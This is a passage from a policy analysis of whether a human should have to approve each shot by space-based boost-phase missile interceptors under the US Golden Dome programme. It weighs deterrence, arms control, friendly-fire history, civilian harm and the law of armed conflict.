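This sequence requires an automated weapon on the other side. An interceptor that hits only rising rockets cannot escalate very far by itself, and no country is known to let software alone launch nuclear missiles. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leaders were dead, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. Automated attacks on satellites are the more likely danger. The argument is fairly weak now, but would become much stronger if Russia or China automated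 its anti-satellite weapons. It also favours limiting the launch of interceptors over limiting their assignment to targets, because the other side can observe a launch but not an assignment made inside a computer.

### A first strike and the weakened retaliation

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike, which would make striking first look safer. *The Shield and the Sword* (2025), a study from the French think tank Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, reports that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov made this charge as soon as Reagan announced his defence plans in 1983. The 1972 ABM Treaty limited both sides' defences partly for this reason.

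A simple calculation shows the effect. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China has at least 600 warheads in all. Not all of them are ready to fire, but 600 is adequate for this calculation.

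Suppose a first strike destroys 90% of the victim's warheads and the victim launches the rest, one on each missile. The attacker has 200 interceptors that can reach those missiles. Each interceptor hits with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the software spreads the interceptors as evenly as it can across the missiles.

| | Victim with 1,550 warheads | Victim with 600 warheads |
|---|---|---|
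| Full attack, warheads arriving despite the defence | 1,410 | 460 |
| Warheads that survive a first strike | 155 | 60 |
| Survivors that arrive despite the defence | 37 | 1 |
| The same, if a 30-second human decision leaves 145 interceptors in reach | 54 | 4 |
| The same, if it leaves 89 in reach | 93 | 12 |

The defence stops about 9% of a full attack by the larger force and 76% of its retaliation after a first strike has weakened it. If the smaller force is struck first, almost none of its retaliation gets through. The last two rows divide the 200 interceptors by about 1.4 and 2.25, the American Physical Society's factors for a 30-second decision against slow-burning and fast-burning missiles.

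A leader considering a first strike would need great confidence in the assumptions. If all the interceptors shared one flaw, so that they all hit or all missed, all 60 of the smaller force's surviving warheads would have a 30% chance of arriving together. Even one warhead could destroy much of a city.

The number of interceptors needed is also far beyond current plans. The American Physical Society's constellations need 400 to 1,600 interceptors in orbit for each missile in a salvo, so keeping 200 within reach would take 80,000 to 320,000. An attacker would need fewer interceptors if the surviving missiles launched over several hours, because fresh interceptors would keep coming into range. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years for a space-based system designed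 to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. The same office concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even a much larger layered defence, according to *Русия и Китай критикуват САЩ заради "Златния купол" на Тръмп*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа.

According to *The Shield and the Sword*, most Russian experts accept that American defences do not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate in the short term, but they want to prepare for what may come later. Such preparation can be dangerous. In one example, China would need about 1,200 warheads, twice as many as it has now, to be sure of landing about 20 after suffering a first strike. At its recent pace of about 100 new warheads a year, this would take six years. It could get the same result with 600 warheads by doubling the share that survives. Submarines and mobile launchers would help, but so would launching the missiles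 as soon as a warning arrives, and a false alarm could then start a war.

A phase limit would do less for this problem than the table suggests. A government about to launch a nuclear first strike would hardly respect a rule about its software settings. A limit on use would protect the victim only if switching to automatic fire took months. This is a reason to prefer a ban on developing an automatic mode, as in Section 224, or a cap on the number of interceptors.

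In *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026), the former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg calls the belief that defending the homeland is destabilising an error left over from the Cold War. He argues that defences complicate an attacker's plans, make threats of a limited strike less useful, and save lives if deterrence fails through accident or miscalculation. The calculation supports him on limited strikes. Against ten missiles, the defence could fire 20 of its 200 interceptors at each one, or at least eight if the decision to fire took 30 seconds. His case for having a defence is therefore compatible with requiring a person to order it to fire, provided the defence is large enough.

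### Losing the phase when one hit stops every warhead

Opponents of a limit argue that the boost phase is the only time when one interceptor can destroy all of a missile's warheads and decoys, and that people are too slow to use it. If they are right, a limit would deprive the defence of its best chance to intercept. Trachtenberg makes the first half of this argument in support of space-based weapons. He writes that missiles are easiest to track and most vulnerable early in flight, and he cites studies in which space-based defences have the widest coverage and the most chances to fire.

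An interceptor with a 0.7 chance of hitting a ten-warhead missile during its burn stops seven warheads on average. Once the missile has released its warheads, stopping seven on average takes ten interceptors with the same hit probability, one for each warhead. Ten convincing decoys would raise that to 20.

If the comparison includes interceptors on the wrong side of the Earth, keeping one within reach takes 400 to 1,600 in orbit, compared with 10 or 20 on the ground. A space-based defence can still be the better choice if decoys make midcourse defence unworkable, because no number of ground-based interceptors would then be enough.

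Trachtenberg also quotes a study's prediction that space-based defences will make missiles a less attractive purchase for other countries. The estimated prices suggest the opposite. For each slow-burning missile that an adversary adds to its salvo, the defence needs about 400 more interceptors. Even at a tenth of the estimated price, those interceptors would cost about $1 billion, more than an ICBM.

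The objection is strongest against a strict limit that forbids software even to recommend which interceptor to fire at which target, because a crew could not handle a salvo by hand. It is weaker against a rule that lets a person approve the software's plan, because the earlier time budget showed that the defence would then only need more interceptors.

### A delay the attacker knows about

An attacker can learn from a published rule that the defence will wait for a decision. The attacker can then build missiles that burn faster, launch them all within the time the decision takes, or jam the link between the crew and the satellites. Opponents conclude that a limit would weaken the defence more in a real war than any calculation with a fixed delay suggests.

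The threat to the link is the most serious of these. If only a person on the ground can release the interceptors, jamming the signal for three minutes could disarm the whole boost-phase layer. This dependence on the ground might also tempt an attacker to begin a war by striking the control stations. Several control centres and satellites that relay orders to each other would reduce the problem, but some risk would remain under any rule that requires a human order.

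Faster missiles are dangerous with or without a rule. A law can require a human decision without revealing how long crews usually take, although opponents could learn something about this from watching exercises.

An automatic defence is also predictable. If it fires at every plume that meets set criteria, an attacker can launch cheap rockets that meet them and use up the interceptors in range shortly before the real salvo. A crew might be fooled too, but it could hold back some interceptors after the first few rockets behaved oddly. Which weakness is worse depends on the attacker. North Korea has few missiles, so it could gain a lot from using cheap rockets this way. Russia could instead fire more missiles than the constellation can reach.

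### What a mistaken shot costs

One argument against the limit is that the rules that keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons are too strict for interceptors, because missile defence can tolerate more frequent mistakes. Launching a nuclear missile by mistake could kill millions of people, whereas an interceptor launched by mistake destroys at most a rocket, unless there are people on it or beneath it.

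Let P be the chance that a warning is real, M the loss if the missile gets through, and F the cost of shooting at something harmless. If an interceptor hits with probability 0.7, firing is the better choice when

P × 0.7 × M > (1 − P) × F

Suppose that a mistaken shot does a thousandth as much harm as a missile that gets through. The defence should then fire, without waiting for better evidence, whenever the chance of a real attack is above about one in 700.

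The result depends on F, which includes the chance of starting a war. Suppose a mistaken shot has a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear war 100 times as bad as one missile getting through. Then F equals M, and the defence should fire only if the chance of a real attack is above 59%. On an ordinary day, the chance that a warning of a single rocket from a Chinese launch site meant a real attack would be far below that.

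Past shootdowns of airliners give some reason to think that 1% is too high. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, an American warship shot down an Iranian one in 1988, and Iran shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. Hundreds of people died, but none of these mistakes led to war between the countries involved. Destroying a satellite launcher in peacetime might similarly lead to a furious protest and a demand for compensation. But governments had hours or days to respond to the airliner shootdowns, and none of them thought that the other side was trying to destroy its nuclear forces. If the defence destroyed a Chinese rocket during a war over Taiwan, Beijing might well think that its nuclear forces were under attack.

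The argument for automated fire is therefore strongest against a small state with few ways to escalate, and weakest against Russia or China in a crisis.

### Time for leaders

Leaders who expect to lose their missiles on the ground may launch them before the attack arrives. Opponents of a limit argue that a defence able to act without waiting for human approval would give leaders time to find out whether the attack was real. Strategists made a similar case in the 1960s for defending missile fields and command posts, and supporters of Golden Dome say it would help protect American forces for a second strike.

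How much time automated defence against rising missiles would give a president depends on the size of the attack. If 300 missiles were rising and the defence destroyed 40, the president would still face 260, and poor hit assessment would make that number uncertain. If five were rising, the president would have little reason to hurry, because five missiles could not destroy the American submarines at sea. The benefit is clearest for a small attack aimed at the country's leaders. Terminal defences around the capital could provide some of the protection in that case, and a commander can approve their use minutes in advance.

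Automation that reassures the American government can also alarm its adversaries. If Russian or Chinese leaders believe that an American defence could stop the missiles they had left after an American first strike, they have more reason to launch early.

### What Russia and China object to

Russia and China have objected to Golden Dome repeatedly and in detail. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), issued on 8 May, is their main objection. It calls the programme deeply destabilising, accuses Washington of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and objects to interceptors in orbit and plans to destroy missiles before launch. The two governments describe the danger as a first strike followed by defence against a "radically weakened retaliatory strike", the case in the table above. Liang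 points out that earlier joint statements, such as one in 2019, had raised missile defence only briefly.

Russia and China repeated the criticism when President Vladimir Putin visited Beijing in May 2026, calling the US "Golden Dome" project "an obvious threat to strategic stability" (The Straits Times, *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*). They also argued that space-based interception would breach the purposes of the Outer Space Treaty, according to a summary of their joint statement, *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*.

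Russian diplomats repeated the complaint at the UN that autumn. On 8 October Russia and Belarus opposed weapons of any kind in space, according to Вести.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*. Later that month Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry told the General Assembly that Golden Dome would soon put strike weapons in orbit, according to Вести.ru's *МИД*.

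These complaints concern the interceptors, their number and their place in orbit. The 2025 statement does not object to software that assigns targets or opens fire. It mentions artificial intelligence only in a separate passage, which supports more cooperation on its military uses, mainly through the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The summary of the 2026 statement treats AI as a matter of economic development and international governance. All of the two governments' criticisms would still apply to a Golden Dome in which a person approved every shot.

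Neither Russia nor China opposes missile defence as such. Russia has a system around Moscow that can intercept a limited number of ICBMs, and China has tested an interceptor against an intermediate-range target. The Soviet Union accepted the ABM Treaty partly to keep its Moscow system and to avoid a race it knew it could not win. In 2001 Putin said that the American decision to leave the treaty did not threaten Russia's security, but he became much more critical of it after relations worsened. Some of the current Russian and Chinese criticism is probably a bargaining position, though the concern that missile defence could weaken their ability to retaliate is reasonable, especially for China.

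### What each state would gain or give up

Opponents can fairly call a phase limit one-sided, since it would restrict the United States first. A rule that only repeated Section 224 would have little effect on Washington, but one that covered target assignment could remove most of the value of its boost-phase layer against a salvo. In return, the United States would face a lower risk of an accidental clash, and the rule would also bind any Chinese or Russian interceptors later placed in orbit. The second benefit matters more to a government that expects its rivals to catch up.

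China would gain the most from the limit, because its arsenal is smaller than Russia's, so a defence could more easily stop its retaliation, and because interceptors fired at North Korean missiles might pass over its territory. It would give up little now, but it has the industry to build its own constellation and may not want to limit its software in advance. Russia would gain less, because its larger force can get through any defence now planned. It would also give up almost nothing, unless the limit covered defences like the one around Moscow.

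North Korea would benefit without signing the treaty, since the limit would slow the American response to its missiles. Drafters could avoid this by applying the limit only to missiles launched from the parties' territory. The treaty would then let the United States use automatic fire against North Korean missiles, though Section 224 contains no such exception. Satellites can usually identify the country a land-based missile is rising from, but not which country launched a missile from under the sea.

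### Possible trades after New START

Russia and the United States have had no agreed limits on their nuclear forces since New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump turned that down and called for a new treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control was impossible without China. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because its forces were so much smaller. By May it had endorsed keeping the New START ceilings for Russia and the United States, according to *No change in course* (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026), a Polish analysis of the Beijing summit.

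Russian and American negotiators agreed in February that talks should start soon. Six months later there was no dialogue, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (Коммерсантъ, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov warned that American plans for weapons in orbit put talks on a successor treaty at risk (Фенин, *Атомный разрыв*, 2026).

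Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient" and proposes that the five main nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces.

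A large bargain would exchange a cap on American interceptors in orbit for caps on Russian and Chinese warheads. It would address each side's complaints, but it is the hardest to reach. Washington would have to restrict its most prominent defence programme, and China would have to enter talks it has refused to join. Russia has supported that refusal. A phase limit could be one article in such a treaty, but it is too small to be the main American concession because it would leave the interceptors in place.

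A smaller trade looks more plausible. The United States could promise that a person will decide before any weapon fires at a rocket in its boost phase, and Russia and China could promise 24 hours' notice of their missile and space launches. Both promises would reduce the chance that a defence attacks a harmless rocket, and the American one would largely restate Section 224. Russia and China have so far shown little interest in the wider call for launch notices, but the United States did not offer this promise in return.

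A short promise of this kind has a recent precedent. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or agree on any inspections, so the statement was easy to accept but hard to enforce.

Russia and China would have one more reason to hesitate over the limit. They want to keep all weapons out of space, and a rule on how orbital interceptors may fire could imply that such interceptors are acceptable. Drafters could reduce this problem by not singling out weapons in orbit, and by stating that the rule does not make it acceptable to deploy them.

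## Humanitarian and legal arguments for and against the limit

Campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly argue from the danger to civilians. Supporters of a phase limit could do the same, but they would face a strong objection, because an interceptor's target is usually a missile with nobody on board, and a warhead that gets past the defence may destroy a city. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead on a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. ACDIS (2026), an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, estimates that a much larger five-megaton weapon bursting in the air above New York would cause 3.2 million deaths and 4.6 million injuries from its immediate effects.

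Mistaken shots have killed far fewer people. The shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, two allied jets over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 killed 469 people, or about 12 a year since 1988.

By a rough calculation, delaying launch could increase the expected deaths from an attack. The American Physical Society's smallest constellation, 400 interceptors, always has one within reach of a single Hwasong-15 if the interceptor fires immediately. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number needed to 500. A government that added the delay but kept 400 interceptors might have none within reach a fifth of the time. If an interceptor hits with probability 0.7 and the warhead would kill a million people, the delay would add 140,000 expected deaths per attack. Even if the chance of such an attack is one in 1,000 a year, that is 140 expected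 deaths a year.

The government could also buy the other 100 interceptors, for $2 billion to $3.3 billion at the study's prices. The delay would then lead to more spending instead of more deaths, so the humanitarian case for a limit is much stronger if the government buys them.

Automated assignment can still kill civilians in three ways. The software can mistake a harmless object for a missile, a successful hit can drop a live warhead on another country, and the assignment formula can leave some places undefended.

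### Aircraft mistaken for threats

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria, which covered every anti-radiation missile available worldwide, although Iraq was the only threat. The jet also did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault that its crew could not see.

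A person made the decision to fire and had about a minute to make it. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time at less than ten seconds, but the British board had witness statements and the wreckage as evidence. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The case supports requiring a longer pause, but it offers little support for requiring human approval alone, because the crew approved what the computer showed them, as they had been trained to do.

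The second jet was an American F/A-18, which a Patriot missile destroyed on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how a safeguard failed. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired.

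This is the most awkward case for Section 224. A person took a positive step without which no missile would have launched, but did not know that it would open fire. A rule that requires an affirmative human decision should also require that the order to fire does nothing else, so that nobody can give it by accident.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot mistakenly fired on allied aircraft twice, or about once per 20,000 sorties. Because real targets were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 American engagements. A boost-phase defence would have the same problem,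 because on almost every day it operated, all the rockets it detected would be harmless.

The panel wanted operators to have more control. An Army briefing had already recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also warned against "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries operating without contact with headquarters. The battery that hit the Tornado was operating without that contact because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States.

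Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s, is wary of treating human control as a simple fix. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he found that designers had left operators whatever jobs the computer could not do, without checking that people could do them. Crews practised fixed drills when they needed practice in judging confusing situations. On this evidence, a phase limit that gave the decision to a crew trained like the Patriot crews of 2003 would change very little.

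Opponents of a limit can also draw on Hawley's history. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against ICBMs that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space but wrong for the crowded airspace where Patriot operates. Golden Dome's interceptors would also work in space. But Safeguard was built to hit warheads near the end of their flight, after minutes of tracking, whereas a boost-phase defence would fire at a rocket before anyone had established its purpose.

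### Two airliners and a human decision

People decided to fire in both of the worst cases. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. The system's tapes show it climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, but several of the crew thought it was descending, and one remembered it at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The crew had also identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter after an operator saw a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. The investigators thought stress had led crew members to fit later readings to what they already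 believed.

The captain had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first learning of the possible threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report but doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have changed the outcome, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

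The case shows that people can make an error that the machine did not, even with several minutes to decide. But an automatic system might not have spared the airliner either. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew had first labelled this one "unidentified assumed hostile", so software set to fire at approaching aircraft in that category would have killed the same passengers.

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew mistook Flight 752 for a cruise missile soon after it left Tehran and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concludes that the operator had probably failed to align the unit's direction system. An error of 105 degrees would have made an aircraft leaving the airport, which lay southeast of the unit, seem to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.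 Iran says that the operator also fired without the permission he needed. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, call the Iranian account plausible but say that Iran has provided no evidence for it. The Canadian team put more weight on decisions made above the operator, since Iran had left its airspace open and had not warned the airlines.

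If Iran's account is right, the procedure required a superior's approval, but the launcher could fire without it. A software lock that prevented firing without that approval might have saved the aircraft, so software can enforce human approval as well as replace it. Full automation would probably not have helped, because the misaligned unit would have given a computer the same false direction.

Later wars have produced similar mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose two crew members ejected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed poor communication, rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, whose crews also survived. Janes reported that neither government had named the air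 defence unit involved, while ThePrint cited official sources who blamed a Kuwaiti pilot. Until the governments establish who fired, the case is not evidence about automation.

The civilians most likely to be killed by an orbital interceptor fired in error would be astronauts, or people living beneath a destroyed satellite launcher. Airliners fly far too slowly to be mistaken for ICBMs. China and Russia together launch about four crewed capsules a year. At the error rate of one launch in 10,000 used earlier, the chance of hitting a crewed capsule is about 0.04% a year, and its escape rocket might save the crew. Such mistakes would probably kill few people directly, and the larger danger is the escalation that could follow.

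### Warheads that fall short

A successful boost-phase interception can still kill civilians, because the warhead may survive it. The kill vehicle homes in on the missile's body, which is much larger than the warhead, and strikes with the energy of about ten times its own weight in TNT. That is enough to wreck the booster, but the warhead is a separate object built to survive re-entry. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, conclude that a hit is unlikely to disable the warhead and would deflect it only slightly. The warhead then coasts on at the speed it had when the rocket stopped pushing.

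The table below gives the maximum distance a warhead could coast at each speed, assuming a round Earth with no air and a release near the ground. The places listed are on a path from North Korea to Boston. A warhead released at a poor angle would not travel as far.

| Speed at the moment of the hit | Farthest distance | Region below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km a second | 1,000 km | China's northern border with Russia |
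| 4 km a second | 1,900 km | Eastern Siberia |
| 5 km a second | 3,200 km | Siberia's Arctic coast |
| 6 km a second | 5,300 km | Arctic Ocean |
| 7 km a second | 8,900 km | Northern Canada |

The people under this path live in China, Russia and Canada, and may have no part in the war. In a similar example from Kleppner and colleagues, the defence would have to hit a slow-burning missile within 227 seconds of launch to protect Alaska, and the missile's warheads might then strike Russia. They also expect interceptors to start so far away that they must hit at or near the last possible moment. For a missile aimed at Boston, a late hit would probably mean a warhead in Canada. The earlier American Physical Society study on which they worked warned that the defence would find it difficult to time its hits to avoid populated areas, according to Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits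 on boost phase missile defense*.

Such a hit would still save many lives on average. Heilongjiang, China's northernmost province, has about 65 people per square kilometre, so a warhead that devastated a random 100 square miles (260 square kilometres) there would kill about 17,000 people. In Yakutia, the Siberian region further along the path, the same calculation gives fewer than 100. These averages leave out fallout and the chance of hitting a town. The warhead might also fail to explode, since fuses often depend on the conditions of a normal flight, but defenders could not rely on this.

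Opponents of the limit can argue that a government should accept thousands of deaths to prevent a million. Most people would agree if the same population faced both risks, but in this case the defending government would move the danger from its own citizens to foreigners who never consented. The attacker bears most of the blame because it launched the warhead, but that does not settle what the defender owes the people beneath the interception.

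Requiring a human decision would not reliably protect people under the missile's path. If the decision delays the hit by 30 seconds, a missile accelerating at three times the pull of gravity will be about 0.9 km per second faster by then. A warhead that would have landed 3,200 km away would instead land about 5,000 km away. Depending on the path, this could move the danger away from people or toward them. Only a ban on boost-phase hits would remove the risk, but the warhead would then continue to its target.

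Assignment software could reduce deaths from intercepted missiles if designers added to its formula the expected deaths at the place where the warhead would fall. The standard formula counts only the harm a missile does if it gets through, so an interception that drops a warhead on Heilongjiang counts as a complete success. Suppose two interceptors can each hit the same missile with probability 0.7, but the warhead would fall on Heilongjiang if the first hit it and on Yakutia if the second did. The standard formula scores them equally. The amended formula would favour the second, which would save about 12,000 lives on average without reducing the protection of the city under attack. A crew with 30 seconds to act could not make that calculation by hand.

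### Deciding which places to defend first

The values in the formula also determine who goes undefended when interceptors run short. Suppose one missile is heading for a city, where it would kill a million people, and another for a command post, where it would kill 10,000. The defence has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit. If the formula counts only lives, it assigns all three to the missile heading for the city, and the expected death toll is 37,000. If officials value the command post at twice as much as the city, the formula assigns two interceptors to defend the command post and one to defend the city, and the expected death toll rises to about 301,000.

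Officials might have a reason to assign a command post a higher value than a city. The post might direct the rest of the defence, so losing it could lead to the loss of several cities later. But the assigned value would decide whether hundreds of thousands of people were defended, and most of them would never know that anyone had chosen it. Publishing the values would let citizens object, but it would also tell an attacker which places the defence gives up first.

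If lives are counted equally, a small town loses to a large city every time, though its residents have paid the same taxes for the same defence. A government could guarantee each region a minimum level of protection before maximising the number of lives saved, or draw lots between places of similar size. These are political decisions, and an elected official should make them in peacetime. Software that applies those decisions may be fairer than a duty officer who has family in one of the cities.

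A phase limit would do little about this problem, because most of the choosing happens after the impact points are clear, when the limit would no longer apply.

Some boost-phase triage happens years in advance, when people decide how many interceptors to buy. The American Physical Society's estimate of 4,000 interceptors for ten Hwasong-15s leaves out cities in Alaska and in the northern parts of the East Coast, West Coast and Midwest. The defence must hit ten seconds earlier to protect the northern cities and 25 seconds earlier to protect Alaska. By the simple rule used for decision time, which takes 20 seconds off for acceleration, covering the northern cities needs about 400 more interceptors. Covering Alaska as well brings the extra to about 1,200, compared with 1,500 for a 30-second decision. A constellation of 5,500 could give the crew its 30 seconds or cover Alaska, but doing both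 would take about 7,600. If the budget is fixed, allowing time for a human decision reduces protection for people at the edge of the defended area.

### Applying the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict treats an interception as an attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules on protecting civilians as binding custom.

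The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, which include ICBMs but not civilian satellite launchers. The people who plan or decide on an attack need not be certain which one is rising, but they must do everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers could disagree about what "feasible" means here. If the test applies only at the moment of firing, a few seconds of computer analysis may be all that is feasible. If it also applies to planning, a government that chose a design with no time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The second reading is more convincing because the duty also falls on those who plan an attack, but it does not require a state to buy an unlimited number of interceptors to gain a few more seconds.

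Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A hit that might kill 17,000 people in Heilongjiang and would save a million in Boston would probably pass this test. Lawyers disagree on whether saving one's own civilians counts as a military advantage, but destroying a nuclear weapon in use surely does. The test is harder to apply when it is unclear whether the rocket is a weapon, because the harm must then be weighed against an advantage that may not exist.

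The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, the timing and the warning. It would favour a formula that counts foreign deaths, and narrow firing criteria, since overly broad ones contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. It also requires an attacker to cancel an attack when it becomes clear that the target is civilian, which is impossible if nobody can call off the interceptor. Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board faulted the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so, though Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight.

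None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot. A phase limit would go beyond existing law, so its supporters have to argue that it is a sensible new rule, not that the Geneva Conventions already require it. In peacetime the law is stricter in another way. A state that destroys another's satellite launcher has used force against it, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A sincere belief that the rocket was a missile may not be enough to excuse the attack.

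### Responsibility when software chose the target

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if a computer chose the target. The 1972 Liability Convention may go further, because it makes a state that launches a space object liable for damage the object does on the ground, without proof of fault. If an American interceptor fell from orbit onto a Chinese village, Washington would owe compensation. The case is harder if an American interceptor hit a North Korean warhead and diverted it onto the village, because the warhead was North Korea's object but the United States changed where it fell.

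Individuals are much harder to hold responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An engineer who set a threshold too low, or an officer who switched on an automatic mode in good faith, had neither. A commander can be guilty of failing to control subordinates, but software does not count as a subordinate. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap.

The record of human decisions weakens their argument, because people have seldom been punished for mistaken shots either. The US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. American investigators found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). An Army board recommended a reprimand over the F/A-18, but Central Command later announced that no disciplinary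 action was warranted, according to a spokeswoman quoted in Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The exception is Iran, where a military court sentenced ten people over Flight 752 in 2023, though the Canadian investigators had warned against letting junior staff take the blame for senior officials' decisions.

Holding states responsible has also been slow. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Flight 655's Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. In January 2024 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the council of the UN's civil aviation agency over Flight 752. Iran disputed the council's right to hear the case, lost, and appealed to the International Court of Justice (2025) in April 2025. The parties were still arguing about jurisdiction when the four states filed their written reply on 27 March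 2026, more than six years after the shootdown, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

When a person makes the decision, that person can explain what happened, but the explanation may be wrong. The Vincennes crew's memories contradicted the ship's tapes, and the investigators trusted the tapes. A complete record of what the system detected, what it recommended and who approved its settings may matter more for accountability than whether someone pressed a key.

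### The Red Cross position

The Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon stresses that the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The weapon strikes whatever matches a general profile, such as "anti-radiation missile" in the Tornado case.

Since 2021 the organisation has also asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants limits on how long, over what area and on what scale other autonomous weapons can attack. It also wants them used only where no civilians are present, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

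Existing missile defences largely fit these limits. A warship's defences fire at incoming weapons near the ship, over water, for short periods and with an operator watching. The organisation has cited such systems as examples of how armed forces already limit autonomous weapons.

A boost-phase layer in orbit fits the Red Cross's proposed limits badly. It would cover a large part of the globe at all hours and could fire over land where civilians live, and an operator would have seconds to intervene. It may also be unclear early in the flight whether the target is military by nature. A nuclear missile is, but a rising rocket may instead be a satellite launcher, and the two can share a design. China developed its Long March 2 launcher from the DF-5 ICBM. The defence cannot know that the target passes this test until it knows what the rocket carries. The Red Cross has not proposed a phase limit,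 but its limits on time, place and supervision would justify one better than its concern about machines that kill people would.

### Evidence from recent wars

Opponents of a limit can point to lives that automated defences have saved. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles killed nobody. Patriot batteries also killed three allied airmen in that war. Intercepting the missiles may have prevented losses like those of 1991, when a missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery there failed to engage it because a small error in the software's clock had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running, so automation can also fail by not firing.

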